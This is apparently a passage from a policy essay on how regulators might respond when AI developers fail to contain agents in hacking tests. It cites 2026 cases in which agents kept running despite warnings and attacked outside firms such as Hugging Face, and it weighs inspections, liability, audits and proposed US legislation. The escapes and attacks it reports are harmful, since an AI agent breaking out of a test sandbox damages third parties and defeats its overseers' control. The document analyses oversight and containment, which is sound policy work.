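An agency that issues binding guidance publishes its reading of a rule and must follow that reading until it announces a new one. Such guidance could have settled two questions that arose in 2026: whether a hacking test counts as internal deployment, and who has to check the network when a developer hires an outside tester.

An advance ruling applies to one firm's plan. In the US, a taxpayer can describe a transaction to the tax authority and receive a private letter ruling, which binds the authority as long as the description was accurate. Under a similar system for AI, OpenAI could have asked before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether its framework required misalignment safeguards for that model.

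The request would also record what the developer knew and when. Its lawyers might therefore advise against asking, so the agency should promise not to penalise a firm that asked honestly and followed the answer. The agency would have to reply within days, because a developer with a launch date is unlikely to wait for months. It should also publish its answers, with trade secrets removed, so that other firms learn how it interprets the rule.

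### When the warning went astray

A company can pay a fine without finding out where a warning got lost. To prevent another organisational failure, a regulator can require the developer to name the person who receives the alerts for each test, set a time limit for passing them on, and stop the run automatically if nobody has responded by then. The automatic stop is probably the most valuable requirement, because it works even when an alert gets lost. It would have stopped the agents at OpenAI that kept running in May when warnings led to no known action.

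British banks have been subject to related rules since 2016. Each bank must give its regulators a written statement of what every senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The written statement makes it harder for two departments to each assume that the other is in charge. It would help less where the gap in responsibility is between two companies, as it was with Anthropic and Irregular.

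A regulator can hold a drill to check whether these arrangements work. An inspector posts a harmless fake warning about strange traffic and measures how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the run. The company can't shorten that time by writing a better policy. The inspector should also ask what happened to the last employee who stopped an expensive run over a false alarm, because other employees will have noticed how that person was treated.

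### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes an enforcement pyramid that lets a regulator act before it knows the cause. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to use the most severe sanctions rarely, because the threat of them would make persuasion work.

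The pyramid also helps the regulator diagnose the cause, since the regulator sees how the firm responds first to an offer of help and then to rising penalties. Braithwaite later added that the top of the pyramid suits firms that are too incompetent to respond to either advice or penalties. A developer that sincerely tries to contain its agents and keeps failing would end up there and have to stop running them.

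Starting with persuasion makes sense if most firms are willing to comply. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the 1940s, thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the rest would obey if they thought the evaders would be caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles had no systematic evidence for these figures. It adds that resistance is likely to be greater where violations are hard to detect and rules are costly to follow. Both conditions apply to containment.

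Moving gradually up the pyramid is also risky for containment because a single failure can be grave. If a developer's tests carry a 1 per cent chance each month of an escape that does $1 billion of damage, each month the regulator spends trying to persuade the developer by letter exposes the public to an expected loss of $10 million. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that gradual escalation is unsuitable if the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible.

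The pyramid works best when the regulator and the firm meet often. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by refusing to cooperate, and the regulator responds with closer supervision that costs the developer $1 million at each later encounter. Refusing loses the developer money if it expects ten more encounters, but saves it money if it expects only three. Serious containment failures may be several years apart, but the regulator can add smaller encounters in between, such as audits and questions about each new model.

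A regulator can stop a test without blaming the developer. It can halt the dangerous tests on the first day and otherwise begin at the base of the enforcement pyramid, with questions and an offer of help. This removes most of the danger of being patient, though the developer still loses testing time.

### What inspections achieved in California and Gujarat

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from workplaces in hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The injury rate fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or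 the firms' survival.

The agency randomly chose which firms to inspect, so the result can't be explained by inspectors visiting firms that were about to improve anyway. But an inspection combines advice with the threat of a penalty, and the study doesn't show which of them prevented the injuries. That combination may be an advantage for a regulator that doesn't know why a firm is failing.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the second study, was less encouraging. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment covering 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

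Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When left to choose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimate that the regulator's chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. But the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

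A regulator could inspect every leading AI developer because there are so few, so its main choice would be which tests to examine. The Gujarat result favours concentrating on the most dangerous tests. A few random checks would still be worthwhile, because a regulator that relied on developers to identify dangerous tests would have missed the ones everybody considered safe.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports another experiment by the same researchers in Gujarat, covering 473 plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less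 likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

### Tools that need no diagnosis

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents do, however careful it was. A court doesn't have to determine whether the developer was unable or unwilling to contain them, and the developer has to weigh the whole expected harm against the cost of a precaution. A developer that can't contain an agent however much it spends has to decide whether testing the agent is worth the damages it may owe. Negligence law gives it less reason to weigh that harm, because a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing.

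Liability puts less pressure on a firm when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this effect. In the earlier example, a $5 million precaution cut the chance of an $80 million loss from 10 to 2 per cent, so it prevented $6.4 million of expected harm. A firm that would have to pay the full loss would buy the precaution. A firm with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it an expected $4 million, which is less than the precaution costs, and the firm wouldn't buy it.

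Harm that nobody can trace has a similar effect. If victims identify the developer in only three cases out of four, the $5 million precaution reduces a wealthy firm's expected liability by only $4.8 million, so the firm again has a reason not to take it. This is a serious weakness for AI, since victims may not notice an intrusion. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about an intrusion, because a victim who never learns of it will never sue. Strict liability therefore needs to be paired with a duty to keep logs and notify victims, with a much larger penalty for concealing an intrusion than for reporting one.

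Compulsory insurance deals with part of the first problem, since a small firm with enough cover can pay for damage beyond its own assets. Insurers can also require precautions or charge more when they are missing. But insurers have few past incidents on which to base their prices. They would also worry about facing many claims at once. That summer, for example, four developers had trouble with tests built by the same firm.

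No insurer could cover the largest losses people fear from AI. American law handles this problem for nuclear power by requiring each operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. This gives every operator a financial interest in how careful the others are. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making developers pay extra damages when they cause a modest harm through conduct that could have caused an uninsurable one. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case, but the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and specialists disagree widely about that.

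### Illinois, California and the November proposals

From January 2028, the Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has substantially complied. Latham & Watkins explain that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient, and the small number of people qualified to do these audits could make this worse. The state could copy the arrangement that worked in Gujarat by assigning auditors and having someone repeat a sample of their checks.

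The audit is best suited to organisational failure. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power. The audit is less useful against a developer that has written an easy framework for itself, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed that framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying.

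The injunction California seeks against OpenAI would also suit an organisational failure. Xinhua reports that the state wants binding orders to end the unlawful practices and abate the public nuisance, and restitution of money OpenAI improperly obtained. A judge could order the company to monitor every hacking test and name someone who can stop the test. The order would also work if OpenAI was unwilling, because ignoring it would be contempt of court.

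The wording of an injunction would matter a great deal. Perhaps no developer could obey an order never to let an agent escape, but OpenAI could certainly obey an order not to run hacking tests without a live monitor. An injunction would bind only OpenAI. The company's complaint that California has singled it out is a weak defence of its conduct but a reasonable argument for a rule that covers the other developers too.

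Dario Amodei has asked for such a rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The last two principles would slow the use of AI to build better AI, and slow the industry as a whole.

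Of the proposals, the power to block best fits inability, because it could stop a developer from running agents it can't contain. Amodei wants a defined procedure for decisions to block, so that officials don't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Embedded evaluators fit organisational failure and cost avoidance, since they might see a warning that managers missed or a request that managers refused.

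The proposed slowdown would do less for containment than it might seem to. VandeHei and Allen put the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. That wait might not cover tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. But if the wait applied to every company, each would have time to check its sandboxes without falling behind, which would address the commercial reason for hurrying. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, but Amodei argues that voluntary steps aren't enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

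David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and does not work for the many small custom models businesses are building.

Sacks is partly right, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $20 billion. But the heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and Congress could use the same threshold, which would exempt nearly all startups. His point about custom models deserves more attention, because Illinois counts the computing power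 of the original training run as well as any later changes, so a small firm that adapts a very large model might fall under some of the lighter duties. Clearer drafting could fix that without dropping the rules for the largest developers.

Sacks said in September that safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Strict liability would fit that view fairly well, because it lets the developer choose its precautions and makes it pay damages if they fail. The government has so far relied on persuasion instead. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and no new federal law had followed by early December. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation the new Congress passes.

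### A choice with the cause still in doubt

Suppose a regulator learns that a developer's agents have attacked an outside company. It thinks the cause is 60 per cent likely to be inability, 25 per cent unwillingness and 15 per cent organisational failure. It can offer technical help and a year to comply, impose a large fine while the tests go on, or stop the tests until an outsider confirms containment. The table gives an assumed cost to society for each combination of cause and response, in millions of dollars, including lost research and harm from further escapes.

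| Response | If inability (60%) | If unwillingness (25%) | If organisational failure (15%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help and a year to comply | 5 | 80 | 40 | 29 |
| Large fine, tests continue | 40 | 10 | 40 | 32.5 |
| Stop the tests, no fine yet | 15 | 25 | 15 | 17.5 |

Helping an unwilling developer is the most expensive mistake, and fining one that was unable costs half as much. The expected cost of helping is 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 40, or $29 million.

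In this example, the regulator should stop the tests, even though inability is by far the most likely cause and help is the best response to it. Stopping the tests would not turn out very badly under any of the causes, whereas help and the fine each would under some. If the relative probabilities of the other two causes stayed the same, help would become better than stopping the tests once the regulator was about 81 per cent sure of inability, and a fine would become the best response once it was about 63 per cent sure of unwillingness.

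Help would instead have the lowest expected cost if stopping the tests would deprive the public of safety information worth more than $11.5 million. The regulator could then look for a narrower stop, perhaps halting only the tests with no live monitor.

If the regulator knew the cause for certain, it would choose the cheapest response in each column, and the expected cost would fall to $7.75 million. Knowing the cause would therefore save up to $9.75 million compared with stopping the tests and not investigating. That would pay for many interviews and a thorough search of the developer's messages, which the regulator can do while the tests are stopped.
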